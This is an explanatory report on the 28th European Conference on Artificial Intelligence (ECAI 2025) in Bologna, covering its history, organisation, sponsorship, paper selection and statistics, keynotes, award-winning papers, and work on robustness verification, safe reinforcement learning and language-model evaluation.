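# ECAI 2025: the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Bologna

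## What is ECAI, and who brought it to Bologna?

The European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) is a yearly meeting where researchers present new work from every branch of AI, including computer vision, robotics, logic, planning and machine learning. Its 28th edition took place in Bologna, Italy, from 25 to 30 October 2025. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), a federation of AI societies from across Europe, organized it with the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA), the member society that acted as host. The smaller Conference on Prestigious Applications of Intelligent Systems (PAIS), for papers on AI systems in practical use, ran alongside it.

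ECAI publishes research as well as bringing researchers together. Computer scientists often publish their main results in conference proceedings, whereas biologists or economists would use a journal, so having a paper accepted at a selective conference matters for careers. The organisers of the Bologna edition set out the usual procedure in ECAI 2025's *Call for Papers*. Authors submit a paper of at most seven pages, plus one of references. Other researchers judge it on criteria such as originality, soundness and clarity without knowing who wrote it, and the authors have a few days to answer the reviews before the decision. At least one author of each accepted paper must register for the conference with the intention of presenting it. IOS Press published the accepted papers in a proceedings volume with free access. In that volume, *ECAI 2025*, Lynce, Murano and colleagues (2025) report an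 acceptance rate of 23% for the main track.

### From Brighton to a yearly conference

EurAI's *History of ECAI* dates the series from 1974, when the British society AISB organised a "Summer Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour" in Brighton. AISB held three more conferences, in Edinburgh, Hamburg and Amsterdam. In Amsterdam in 1980, Dennis de Champeaux agreed to explore whether Europe's AI researchers could set up a coordinating body. They founded the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence (ECCAI) on 14 July 1982 on the Orsay campus of the University of Paris-Sud. The Orsay conference that year was the first to be called ECAI.

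The numbering began two years later, when Stefano Cerri, the secretary of ECCAI's first board, organised the next conference in Pisa. It was called the "Sixth European Conference on AI", a number that included the four AISB meetings, and every edition since has followed that count. EurAI concedes that the numbering only "(somewhat) justifies" treating 1974 as the starting year. If only the conferences that had the name at the time are counted, Bologna was the 24th.

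For forty years ECAI met only in even years. It was twice held jointly with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the field's long-running worldwide meeting, in Stockholm in 2018 and Vienna in 2022. The 2020 edition, planned for Santiago de Compostela in Spain, moved online because of the pandemic. ECAI became annual with Kraków in 2023, though EurAI's *About* still lists sponsoring "a biennial conference" among the federation's objectives. Santiago hosted the conference in person in 2024, and Bologna was the third edition in three years. EurAI scheduled the fourth, again joint with IJCAI, for August 2026 in Bremen, according to its *IJCAI-ECAI 2026 in Bremen*.

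### How a country comes to host it

ECCAI took the name EurAI in 2015. It is a non-profit association under Belgian law, and its members are associations that must each have independent legal status and at least 25 people actively working in AI. Their delegates meet in a General Assembly, which elects a board every two years. ECAI moves among these societies. According to ECAI 2025's *Sponsorship Opportunity*, written for potential sponsors, the conference goes to a different country each year, and EurAI and the host nation's AI society sponsor it jointly.

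EurAI's *Call for bids to host ECAI-2029* limits bidding to member societies and excludes convention centres, tourism bureaus and professional congress organisers. A bidding society must describe the rooms, travel connections and hotel prices, name the chair of the organising committee, and attach a draft agreement between itself, that chair and EurAI. It must also submit a budget showing the fees at different levels of attendance and estimate how much it can raise from sponsors. The EurAI board comments on the bid, and the General Assembly chooses the host. The Assembly was due to choose the 2029 host during the Bologna conference. The edition went to Dublin, as the Irish funding agency Research Ireland reported in *ECAI 2029 to Take Place in Dublin*.

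The scientific leadership is chosen separately. For the 2027 conference, EurAI invited its board, member societies and Fellows to nominate a general chair and programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, in its *Request for nominations for General Chair & Programme Chairs ECAI-2027*. The candidates then send statements to the General Assembly, and EurAI encourages nominations that would make the chairs more diverse in gender, field and geography. A host society therefore provides the place and the local organisation but doesn't automatically control the programme.

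Both documents concern later editions, and Bologna had been chosen well before them. *Next ECAI conferences*, published by the organisers of ECAI 2023 in Kraków, already listed Bologna before the Santiago edition had taken place, with AIxIA as host "in collaboration with EurAI". It gave the dates as 27 to 31 October, which later changed, and called Bologna the 27th edition, a number that belongs to Santiago.

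### AIxIA and the earlier Italian editions

AIxIA is a non-profit scientific society that Italian researchers founded in 1988. AI groups had been working in the country's universities since the early 1970s. The AIxIA 2024 website lists the society's aims as raising public awareness of AI, encouraging its teaching and promoting research. Much of its work has consisted of meetings. AIxIA's *History* (2018) describes two alternating series, conferences in even years and congresses in odd ones, which later became a single yearly event. One of the congresses met in Bologna in 1999.

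Bologna was the third ECAI held in Italy and the second hosted by AIxIA. The first Italian edition was in Pisa in 1984, four years before AIxIA existed. The second was in 2006 in Riva del Garda, a town in Trentino. AIxIA hosted it, and ITC, a research institute in Trento, organised it, according to EurAI's *ECAI Conferences*. EurAI's list of host cities includes both earlier editions, and AIxIA's history independently confirms the 2006 one.

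AIxIA seems to skip its own conference in years when it hosts ECAI. The society records that it organised no other event in 2006 because it hosted ECAI in Riva del Garda. The same apparently happened in 2025, since its 23rd international conference met in Bolzano in November 2024 and the 24th, AIxIA 2026, was scheduled for Perugia in October 2026. Soon after the Bologna conference, on 26 and 27 November 2025, the society's members voted for new officers, and in January 2026 AIxIA announced Andrea Orlandini as its new president.

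### The people who ran the Bologna edition

The two programme chairs were Inês Lynce and Aniello Murano. Lynce is a professor at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and president of the board of INESC-ID, a research institute there. Murano is a professor of computer science at the University of Naples. INESC-ID's *In the Media* (2025), which summarises an article about the pair in the Naples newspaper *Il Mattino*, lists their posts, and the call for papers confirms them as programme chairs.

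Beneath them was a large reviewing body with three levels: area chairs, senior committee members and ordinary committee members. ECAI 2025's *Program Committee* lists 74 area chairs. Some members of the reviewing body had helped run the previous year's conference in Santiago. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, its general chair, and Francisco Melo of Lisbon, one of its two programme chairs, were area chairs for Bologna. The other programme chair, Ulle Endriss of the University of Amsterdam, reviewed papers and received one of the awards for outstanding committee members.

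Serena Villata and Mauro Vallati signed the PAIS call for papers as its organisers. Nicola Gatti of Politecnico di Milano handled sponsorship. Matteo Baldoni, writing from the University of Turin on behalf of the publicity chairs, announced the opening of submissions in *ECAI 2025* (Baldoni, 2025), a message to a mailing list for researchers on software agents. The secretariat was a commercial firm, Planning Congressi of Bologna. EurAI bars such companies from bidding for the conference but evidently allows a host society to hire one.

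Eight people edited the proceedings. Four of them are the programme chairs and the PAIS organisers, and the others are Federico Chesani, Michela Milano, Andrea Omicini and Mehdi Dastani.

### Dates, venues and the case for Bologna

The conference sessions ran for six days at two sites. The workshops, tutorials and doctoral consortium, a meeting for PhD students to discuss their research, took place at the University of Bologna's Engineering School on Saturday 25 and Sunday 26 October. The main conference and PAIS took place at the Bologna Congress Center from Monday 27 to Thursday 30 October. Palazzo Re Enzo, a historic building, hosted the welcome reception on Sunday evening and the conference dinner on Wednesday. The organisers warned that entry to the reception would be staggered because the building was small.

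The organisers published those plans on the ECAI 2025 home page, and the conference kept to the dates. AIhub's *#ECAI2025* (2025), a round-up of attendees' posts that appeared the day after the closing, also describes a first weekend of workshops and a main conference from the 27th. A listing by the university's AI centre, University of Bologna's *ECAI2025*, gives 26 October as the start date, which leaves out the first day of workshops.

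The organisers' case for Bologna began with its university, which traces its foundation to 1088 and which they called the oldest in the world. They also cited the city's computing facilities. CINECA, a consortium that runs supercomputers for Italian research, has what they called the largest Italian computing centre for big data, and the European weather forecasting centre also has its data centre in the city. Finally, they wrote that the surrounding region has more startup companies per inhabitant than any other in Italy, though they gave no figure or source.

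Most of this text was about two years old. The notice on the Kraków website makes the same case in almost the same words, and also gives train times to Florence and Milan and praises the restaurants. By 2025 the organisers had added a sustainability theme, writing that many researchers were using AI on problems of sustainability and that AI would be "the key" to understanding the subject as a whole, across the planet's ecosystems and societies. The theme probably had little effect on which papers were submitted. The call for papers listed fourteen areas, from computer vision to uncertainty, and sustainability was not one of them, though an author working on it could have submitted under "Multidisciplinary Topics" or a relevant technical heading.

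### Sponsorship

The organisers offered companies five levels of sponsorship. They said the money would widen participation, for instance by supporting students and junior researchers.

| Level | Price before VAT | Free registrations | Exhibition stand | Job adverts on the website | Speaking slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main partner | €60,000 | 10, with the social dinner | 2 modules | up to 10 | opening or closing session; industry session |
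| Platinum | €30,000 | 7 | 2 modules | up to 7 | industry session |
| Gold | €20,000 | 5 | 1 module | up to 5 | industry session |
| Silver | €10,000 | 3 | none | up to 3 | none |
| Bronze | €5,000 | 2 | none | up to 2 | none |

Every sponsorship level also put the company's name and logo in the proceedings, on the website and on signs at the venue. All sponsors got the same access to students' CVs, although a main partner paid twelve times as much as a bronze sponsor. The organisers estimated that about a quarter of participants would be master's or PhD students. They invited students to send in their CVs and planned to pass these to the sponsors a few days before the conference, so that recruiters could arrange to meet candidates over coffee or lunch.

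The footer of the ECAI 2025 website lists no main partner and only two commercial sponsors, the Chinese technology company Huawei (platinum) and Sage (bronze). The institutional partners were the regional government, the tourism body VisitEmilia and the University of Bologna. If both companies paid the list price, commercial sponsorship came to €35,000 before tax. That is about €23 for each of the 1,500 participants the organisers expected when they drew up the sponsorship offer, so registration fees or public money must have paid for most of the event.

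Huawei's presence went somewhat beyond the published platinum package, which included a talk in the industry session. In ECAI 2025's *Schedule at a Glance*, a plan from before the conference, the organisers also set aside an afternoon slot for a co-located Huawei event. They put question marks on several other items in the plan, including a panel on AI regulation, but not on the Huawei event.

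## How were papers chosen, and what was on the programme?

The ECAI 2025 submission site opened on 10 April, and authors had to register an abstract of 100 to 300 words by 29 April. The programme chairs used these abstracts to find suitable reviewers, so in the call for papers the organisers prohibited placeholders and significant later changes. The full paper was due on 6 May. Authors could also attach an appendix, code or data, but the organisers warned that reviewers might not look at them.

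Reviewers had about seven weeks to judge the anonymous papers, and from 23 June authors had 72 hours to reply. The chairs were to announce their decisions on 10 July, and they seem to have kept to the timetable, since ECAI 2025's *Latest News* (2025) dates the publication of the list of accepted papers to 22 July. Final versions were due on 26 August. If none of a paper's authors had registered by 3 September, the paper lost its place in the proceedings.

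Authors whose paper another conference had rejected in the previous twelve months could choose to attach the old reviews, the rejected version and a one-page letter explaining what they had changed. The new reviewers would see all of this from the start, which could save them from repeating work but also showed them the faults earlier reviewers had found.

### Rules for authors and reviewers

Nobody could be an author of more than eight submissions. The organisers gave no reason for the cap, but it was probably meant to limit the "significant strain" that peer review puts on researchers, which was their reason for banning papers under review elsewhere. In February they asked for volunteer reviewers who had a PhD, publications at good AI conferences and some reviewing experience. They also reserved the right to call on authors who weren't students.

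Authors could include AI-generated text only if the paper documented the system's role, as it would when reporting an experiment on a chatbot. They were free to use AI to polish their own writing. The two uses are hard to distinguish, because a chatbot asked to polish a paragraph may rewrite all of it. The organisers did not say how they would detect or penalise violations.

An ethics statement was optional, but reviewers could flag a submission they thought broke principles such as avoiding harm or respecting privacy. A senior member of the programme committee then examined it, and the organisers could require the authors to add a discussion of the problem.

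For the main track in Bologna, the organisers planned to assign papers at random, within the limits of the timetable, either to a talk or to a poster with a short "spotlight" presentation. They told authors that the format was not meant to reflect a paper's quality, whereas many AI conferences give talks to the papers with the best reviews and posters to the rest. The rewards for the best papers were the outstanding paper awards and invitations to a faster review at the journal *Artificial Intelligence* or the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

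### Submissions and acceptances

In the proceedings, Lynce, Murano and colleagues report that the main track received 3,266 abstracts, of which 2,667 became full papers. Nearly a fifth of the abstracts had no full paper submitted, probably because registering an abstract did not commit anyone to finishing the paper. The acceptance rate was 23% of full papers, or 19% of abstracts.

The proceedings' summary gives acceptance rates but not the number of accepted papers. The totals below are counts of the entries in ECAI 2025's *Accepted Papers*, and they fit the published rates.

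| Track | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 2,667 | 624 | 23% |
| PAIS | 82 | 37 | 45% |
| Demos | 81 | 27 | 33% |

The official list also includes 15 journal-track papers. They had recently appeared in one of the two journals, and their authors had never presented them at a conference with archival proceedings. The volume contains only their abstracts.

*European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI)*, a page on the conference statistics site OpenAccept, gives 626 accepted main-track papers, two more than the official list. Two late withdrawals would explain the difference, but that is a guess. The acceptance rate rounds to 23% with either count.

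### Was it a record?

Lynce, Murano and colleagues call the 3,266 abstracts a "record total". OpenAccept's figures for full papers in earlier years allow a check.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Joint with IJCAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 656 | 177 | 27% | no |
| 2018 | 3,470 | 710 | 20% | yes |
| 2020 | 1,363 | 365 | 27% | no |
| 2022 | 4,537 | 679 | 15% | yes |
| 2023 | 1,631 | 391 | 24% | no |
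| 2024 | 2,344 | 547 | 23% | no |
| 2025 | 2,667 | 626 | 23% | no |

Bologna's submission total is a record only among the editions that ECAI held on its own, because the two joint meetings with IJCAI each received more full papers than Bologna received abstracts. Comparing only stand-alone editions is fair, since IJCAI attracts authors who might never submit to ECAI. Bologna received four times as many papers as the stand-alone 2016 conference. The acceptance rate has hardly changed since 2023, so the number of accepted papers has grown roughly in proportion to submissions.

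According to INESC-ID's summary of the article in *Il Mattino*, submissions had risen by 20% and were double the number for 2023. OpenAccept's figures show smaller rises of 14% over 2024 and 64% over 2023. The doubling may come from comparing abstracts with full papers, because Bologna's 3,266 abstracts are almost exactly twice the 1,631 full papers of 2023. The 20% could be a rise in abstracts, which would require about 2,700 in 2024.

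*Il Mattino* also reported 2,500 participants and record attendance. The organisers had expected over 1,500 when they were looking for sponsors. They later published figures for submissions and acceptances but not attendance, so the newspaper is the only source for the number of people who came. The number is plausible for a conference with about 700 papers and a weekend of workshops. But the article appeared while the conference was still on, and it also gives "over 2500" as the number of reviewers, so the newspaper may have mistaken one figure for the other.

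The attendance record is also hard to confirm. A year earlier, EurAI's president, Carles Sierra, had already called the Santiago edition the largest ECAI "we can remember", according to *ECAI 2024 claims public contribution in the AI* by CiTIUS, a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela.

The newspaper's programme figures are closer to the official ones. It reported "over 700 papers", which matches the accepted list if all four tracks are counted (703 papers). Its figure of 60 workshops is rounded up from the 56 on ECAI 2025's workshop list.

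### The programme

The workshops and tutorials took place over the first weekend. Two of the 56 workshops ran for two days, two for a day and a half, 25 for one day and 27 for half a day, so on average more than twenty were running at any moment. Some belonged to long series, such as the 27th workshop on configuration, the problem of assembling a product from compatible parts. Others covered AI in finance, quantum computing, multi-agent pathfinding and the history of AI in Europe. The programme also had more than 20 half-day tutorials, according to AIhub's *Looking ahead to #ECAI2025* (2025), and the organisers scheduled the doctoral consortium for the Saturday. ECAI 2025's *Doctoral Consortium Chairs* lists Ana Ozaki of the universities of Bergen and Oslo and Hélène Verhaeghe of UCLouvain in Belgium among the consortium's organisers.

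Each day from Monday to Thursday had one keynote, with parallel paper sessions around it. Posters and demos were presented in the late afternoon on the first three days. The demos were working systems, and in the *Call for Demo Papers* the organisers announced plans for a public vote for the best one. The accepted demos included a reader for handwritten tax forms, an advisory tool for aviation and a planner for the ground logistics of Beluga cargo aircraft.

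Two of the four keynote speakers, Marta Kwiatkowska and Mohit Bansal, chose topics in trustworthy AI. The other two, Marco Dorigo and Edith Elkind, study how a group of robots or voters can act as a whole.

Dorigo, who co-directs the AI laboratory IRIDIA at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, is best known for ant colony optimisation, a search method modelled on how ants find food. His keynote was about steering swarms of robots. In a fully self-organised swarm, each robot responds only to what is near it. The swarm can grow, and it survives the loss of any member, but an operator has no obvious way to redirect it. A central controller solves that problem, but it can handle only so many robots, and if it fails, the whole swarm stops.

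In his abstract in ECAI 2025's *Keynote Speakers*, Dorigo proposes a swarm of ground robots and drones that form a hierarchy by exchanging messages locally, and rearrange it as conditions change. If a robot at any level fails, another can take its place. The swarm can also split into separately controlled groups and merge again. Dorigo writes that experiments have demonstrated all of this and that the design keeps the scalability of ordinary swarms. The abstract doesn't give the number of robots, which readers would need to assess the scalability claim.

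Elkind, of Northwestern University, studies elections that choose several winners at once. Suppose voters must fill ten seats, and 60% of them approve only of party A's candidates while the other 40% approve only of party B's. If the ten candidates with the most approvals win, party A takes every seat. A proportional method would give it six and party B four. Real voters' approvals usually overlap, so it's less obvious which groups deserve a seat, and researchers have proposed competing definitions of a proportional result. Elkind's talk surveyed recent work on these definitions and on extending them to richer settings. Her examples of "winners" included members of parliament, dishes at a reception and statements about a controversial topic. The subject is well established at ECAI, and the main track had papers on choosing committees, dividing seats among districts or parties, and letting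 residents vote on a city's budget.

The organisers also invited eight researchers to give shorter talks in a series called Frontiers in AI, choosing people whose work they thought was especially innovative. Each talk has a matching invited paper in the proceedings. Most of the eight spoke on verifying, explaining or controlling AI systems.

An hour-long panel on equity, diversity and inclusion took place in the main hall over lunch on the Tuesday, when it did not compete with paper sessions. Its aim, according to ECAI 2025's *Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion Panel*, was to discuss how more people could take part in AI research on equal terms. The panellists were Chris Freeman, who builds rehabilitation robots at the University of Southampton and is responsible for equality matters in his department; Elisa Marengo of the University of Turin, who works on teaching children about AI; Tom Lenaerts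 of Brussels, who studies cooperation; and Nardine Osman of the Spanish National Research Council, who leads a research line on ethics and AI.

### The main-track prizes

The organisers gave outstanding paper awards to three main-track papers and one PAIS paper. According to ECAI 2025's *Paper Awards*, they looked at the reviews, took nominations from the programme committee and asked outside experts before the chairs decided. One of the main-track winners, FAIRGAME, tests AI agents for bias by having them play games against each other. The other two are theoretical papers in older branches of the field, and their abstracts appear in AIhub's *Winners of the #ECAI2025 outstanding paper awards announced* (2025).

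Anna Wilhelm and Álvaro Torralba worked on classical planning, the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting point to a goal when every action has a predictable effect. A planning program searches through possible situations, or states, whose number grows very quickly. If it can prove that state A is at least as close to the goal as state B, it may be able to discard B. Planners usually prove this by comparing the states one fact at a time, but existing methods accept one fact as better than another only if it is at least as good in every possible context.

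For example, a traveller who wants to catch a train is usually better off at the station than at home. But if the ticket is still at home, the station is worse, so an existing method would rank neither place above the other. Wilhelm and Torralba let the program record that the station is better if the traveller has the ticket. They also propose ways to find useful conditions automatically. Even a single condition let the planner discard many states in certain domains, though the abstract doesn't suggest that the gain is general.

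Camille Bourgaux, Anton Gnatenko and Michaël Thomazo proved that no computer program can always answer queries about facts written in a language called TEL. This had been an open question since TEL was introduced. TEL extends EL, a deliberately simple description logic, with a way to state that something will be true a given number of steps later. Description logics are formal languages for describing categories and the relations between them, so that a computer can draw conclusions from the descriptions.

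The three authors found that parts of TEL correspond to certain formal grammars, sets of rules for generating strings of symbols. The important ones are conjunctive grammars, in which a rule can require a string to satisfy two descriptions at once. For example, one description might require as many a's as b's, and the other as many b's as c's. Strings such as *aabbcc* satisfy both, and an ordinary context-free grammar can't generate exactly the set of such strings.

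The correspondence means that a TEL description can unfold over time without ever settling into a repeating cycle, so a program can't rely on checking one cycle and stopping. It also means that query answering in full TEL is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The paper also uses the correspondence to identify restricted versions of TEL in which query answering is possible and existing software for conjunctive grammars can be reused.

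### PAIS and the parcel sorter

PAIS was in its 14th edition, and the organisers called it the largest showcase of real AI applications in the world, without giving a figure. The page limit and deadlines were the same as in the main track, but the review criteria differed. Both tracks' calls for papers list relevance, significance and quality of presentation. ECAI 2025's *Call for PAIS Papers* adds impact and the maturity of the application, and omits originality. A PAIS paper could therefore succeed by making a known method useful.

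The organisers distinguished between deployed applications, which had been in production for some time, and emerging ones, which were still being prototyped, simulated or tested in the field. A paper on a deployed application had to explain the application's benefits, show how much of its success was due to AI and draw lessons for other applications. A paper on an emerging application had to argue convincingly that the application needed AI, or at least gained from it.

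Reviewers of PAIS papers knew who the authors were, because it's often impossible to describe a system in use at a company without identifying the company. The programme committee also suggested which papers should be talks and which posters, instead of leaving it to chance. The acceptance rate was 45%, almost twice that of the main track. The standard may have been lower, or people with a working system to describe may be a more select group.

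The theme for 2025 was the impact of AI on law, mobility and the environment, but the 37 accepted papers only partly reflect it. Several deal with environmental topics such as drought, litter and emissions from gas turbines, and one forecasts traffic. None of the titles is plainly about law, and at least six papers concern manufacturing or the inspection of industrial parts.

The invited speaker was Roni Stern, a computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University in Israel who previously worked at the Palo Alto Research Center. According to ECAI 2025's *PAIS Invited Speaker*, he has worked since 2010 on multi-agent path finding, which means planning routes for many robots or vehicles so they don't collide. His other interests include diagnosing faults automatically and applying AI to software engineering.

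The PAIS prize went to Loris Roveda, Marco Maccarini and three colleagues for a system that sorts parcels. Workers often do this by hand, and the repetitive movements can injure them. Existing sorting machines usually follow fixed rules that cover only a limited range of parcels and situations. The team instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a reward which ones work.

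Their machine is a sorting module from SAIET Engineering. Its surface is a grid of actuators that move the parcels, and each actuator has two possible actions. Even a grid of 16 would have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combined settings, which helps to explain why hand-written rules cover so few cases. The team first built a computer model of the module, including collisions between parcels, and trained the program there with a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO improves a strategy in small steps, so that one bad update doesn't undo what the program has learned. During training, the team varied the number of parcels, their sizes and where they entered.

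The team then moved the trained program to the real module. Cameras filmed the parcels, and the image-recognition system YOLO tracked their positions, which were the program's only input. The program correctly sorted 96.5% of parcels of the kinds it had trained on and 94% of parcels of new kinds, meeting the team's targets for both. The small drop is encouraging, because programs trained in simulation often do much worse on real equipment and unfamiliar objects. For a warehouse the errors matter more, because someone would still have to sort the failed parcels by hand, 35 in every thousand for familiar kinds and 60 for new ones.

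## How much of the conference dealt with trustworthy AI and safety?

Trustworthy AI, the usual European label for work on making AI systems robust, fair, explainable, private and accountable, was a major topic of the invited talks and workshops. The amount of work on AI safety is harder to measure because the term covers everything from preventing robots from hitting walls to keeping very capable systems under human control. The Bologna programme had a fair amount on problems like robot collisions but almost nothing on human control of very capable systems.

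### The invited talks

Marta Kwiatkowska of the University of Oxford gave a keynote called "Provably Robust Artificial Intelligence? A Formal Methods Perspective". Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property, instead of testing it on examples. Kwiatkowska led the development of PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to reach a bad state. Mohit Bansal of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill gave a keynote called "Trustworthy Planning Agents for Collaborative Reasoning and Multimodal Generation". It covered AI agents that plan and reason together, and systems that generate images or video as well as text.

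At least five of the eight shorter Frontiers in AI talks were about trust, judging by the titles AIhub published before the conference. Alessandro Abate spoke on "neural proofs". In his earlier work, a neural network proposes a mathematical certificate that a system is safe, and a separate program checks it. Eleonora Giunchiglia compared verifying a finished network with building logical requirements into it from the start. Przemysław Biecek spoke on verifying, explaining and controlling models, Nava Tintarev on measuring the quality of explanations, and Mykola Pechenizkiy on fairness in machine learning.

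### Proving that a network is robust

In this field, a classifier *f* is called locally robust at an input *x* if it makes the same decision for every input within distance ε of *x*. In symbols, *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε. The distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, so every pixel in a photograph can become brighter or darker by up to ε without changing the decision.

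For a simple model the proof takes one line. Suppose a bank's program computes the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and approves a loan if the score is above a threshold, and one applicant is above it by 0.5. If each input can change by up to ε, the score falls most when *x*₁ falls by ε and *x*₂ rises by ε, which lowers it by 2ε + ε = 3ε. At ε = 0.1 the score falls by at most 0.3, so the decision can't flip. At ε = 0.2 it can fall by 0.6, and the decision can flip. The calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which testing can't do.

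Deep networks are harder because they aren't linear. A typical neuron passes its input on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Each neuron that could do either doubles the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Verification programs avoid listing the cases by calculating a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. But the ranges don't record how values depend on each other. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, yet subtracting the two ranges gives anything from −1 to 1. After many layers the ranges can be too wide to be useful. The general problem is NP-complete, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

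*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) proposes a way to get a useful result when the ranges of a neural network's possible output scores overlap. Its example is a robot that reads road signs. After a small disturbance to the image, the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4, so either could win. An ordinary verifier must split the problem into smaller pieces or give up. The proposed method lets an analyst group the labels beforehand. If "stop" and "yield" both belong to a group of critical signs, and no sign outside the group can win, the verifier returns "abstract safe". This means the robot might confuse the two signs but won't mistake either for a 50 mph sign.

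They tested this on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, using 50 test cases with a limit of 100 seconds each. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale.

| Largest change to a pixel | Confusions tolerated | Safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | none | 46 | – | 4 | 0 |
| 1/255 | within a category, such as cat and dog | 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
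| 1/255 | among animals or among vehicles | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | none | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | within a category, such as cat and dog | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | among animals or among vehicles | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

At the larger change, the broadest grouping cuts the unresolved cases from 12 to 4. The number of fully safe cases stays at 27, so all of the gain comes from proving a weaker claim. The value of that claim depends on the groups, and Marzari and colleagues accept that these depend on the analyst's judgement. Their own CIFAR10 hierarchy puts horses among both the mammals and the land vehicles, so mistaking a car for a horse would count as acceptable.

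The method is more persuasive in the other experiment, where a simulated robot has to follow a walking person without bumping into them. When the person comes towards the robot, backing straight away quickly counts as safe, and backing away slowly while turning counts as tolerable. The robot's response was still tolerable with a bright patch on the camera image or noise across all the inputs, but a patch of dead pixels made it unsafe. Ordinary verification would have marked all three as unsafe, so an engineer would not have known to worry about the dead pixels first.

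### Blocking unsafe actions

A reinforcement-learning agent can do damage while it is still learning, before there is a finished network to verify. A shield is a component that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes placing the shield either before the learner, to give it only safe actions to choose from, or after it, to replace its unsafe choices. Both versions need a model of the environment to determine which actions are safe, but they offer a guarantee. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, describes shielding as a method that "ensures provable safety".

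*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents ADVICE, a shield for cases where nobody has such a model. ADVICE first lets the agent explore unprotected. It labels an action in a given situation as unsafe if it led directly to failure, and as safe if it led directly to success or came at the start of an attempt. It leaves out the rest as inconclusive.

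ADVICE then trains a network to map each of these examples to a point in a space. For two examples at distance *d*, the training penalty is *d*² if they have the same label and max(0, *m* − *d*²) if they don't. Training therefore pulls examples with the same label together and pushes safe and unsafe examples apart until *d*² reaches the margin *m*.

When the agent proposes a new action, ADVICE finds the nearest examples on the map and allows the action if at least *K* of them are safe (for instance, seven out of ten). ADVICE adjusts *K* during training based on how often the agent has recently failed. If an action doesn't pass, ADVICE tries a range of alternatives and chooses the passing one with the highest expected reward. If none passes, the agent takes its original action.

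Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE leads to about 50% fewer safety violations than leading alternatives, while earning a competitive level of reward. Its protection starts after 500 to 1,000 training episodes, whereas an earlier shield needed about 10,000. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because failures have to occur in training before ADVICE can recognise them. Although such failures do little harm in a simulator, they could be serious if a real robot is training near people.

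### Language models as players and moral advisers

Two other papers tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), the prize-winning paper on agents that play games, compared the models' choices with the predictions of game theory. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, two agents who cooperate get a penalty of 2 each, and two who defect get 6 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10. Defecting brings a lower penalty whatever the other agent does (0 instead of 2, or 6 instead of 10), so the theory predicts both will defect, although both would be better off cooperating.

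The players were Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an OpenAI model listed as GPT-4 but called GPT-4o in the results. They played ten-round games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin. The instructions gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality, and only some agents knew how many rounds there would be. The agents made 72,000 decisions in total.

The agents mostly defected, as predicted, but their behavior varied with the language, which it shouldn't if only the penalties matter. Penalties were generally lower in English, a sign of more cooperation, and stayed high in Mandarin and Vietnamese, especially for Mistral Large. Agents also cooperated more when they knew the number of rounds, the opposite of what textbook theory predicts. Rational players defect in a known last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. They then have no reason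 to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that agents who know when the game ends can plan for it, but this doesn't address the argument for defecting.

The other game rewards two players for choosing the same option, though each prefers a different one. By the last round, Claude's agents coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama's still mostly failed to.

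The authors also tested whether the models were inclined to cooperate or were just remembering the well-known prisoner's dilemma. They retold the game as a story about plane-crash survivors who must decide whether to hunt together. They report that cooperation stayed "consistently high", which is hard to reconcile with their finding that agents mostly defected. The models also recognised the disguised game when asked, so the test couldn't separate the two explanations.

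The scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the experiments ran in February 2025 and newer models have replaced all four. The software has stayed useful for longer, and *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extends it to different stakes and to a game where several players choose whether to contribute to a common pot.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as moral advisers. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value, and most tests of it check whether a model reaches the approved verdict. A model can do that by copying a pattern in its training data, so Galatolo and colleagues wanted to test its reasons.

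They also have a philosophical argument for this. If an AI system decides for people, it must pick one contested moral theory, and its users' own judgement may deteriorate. If it applies whatever principles users supply, it only reinforces their existing views. An adviser that sets out the relevant considerations avoids both problems, but only if it reasons well.

In the proposed procedure, the model first turns a broad value into a rule for the situation, then checks the likely consequences of each option against that rule. For a nurse who notices a colleague's mistake, loyalty might mean speaking to the colleague first, and honesty might mean telling the patient. The second step is mostly deduction, or working out what follows from a rule. The first seems closer to abduction, or inferring the most plausible reading, because no formula leads from "loyalty" to a particular action.

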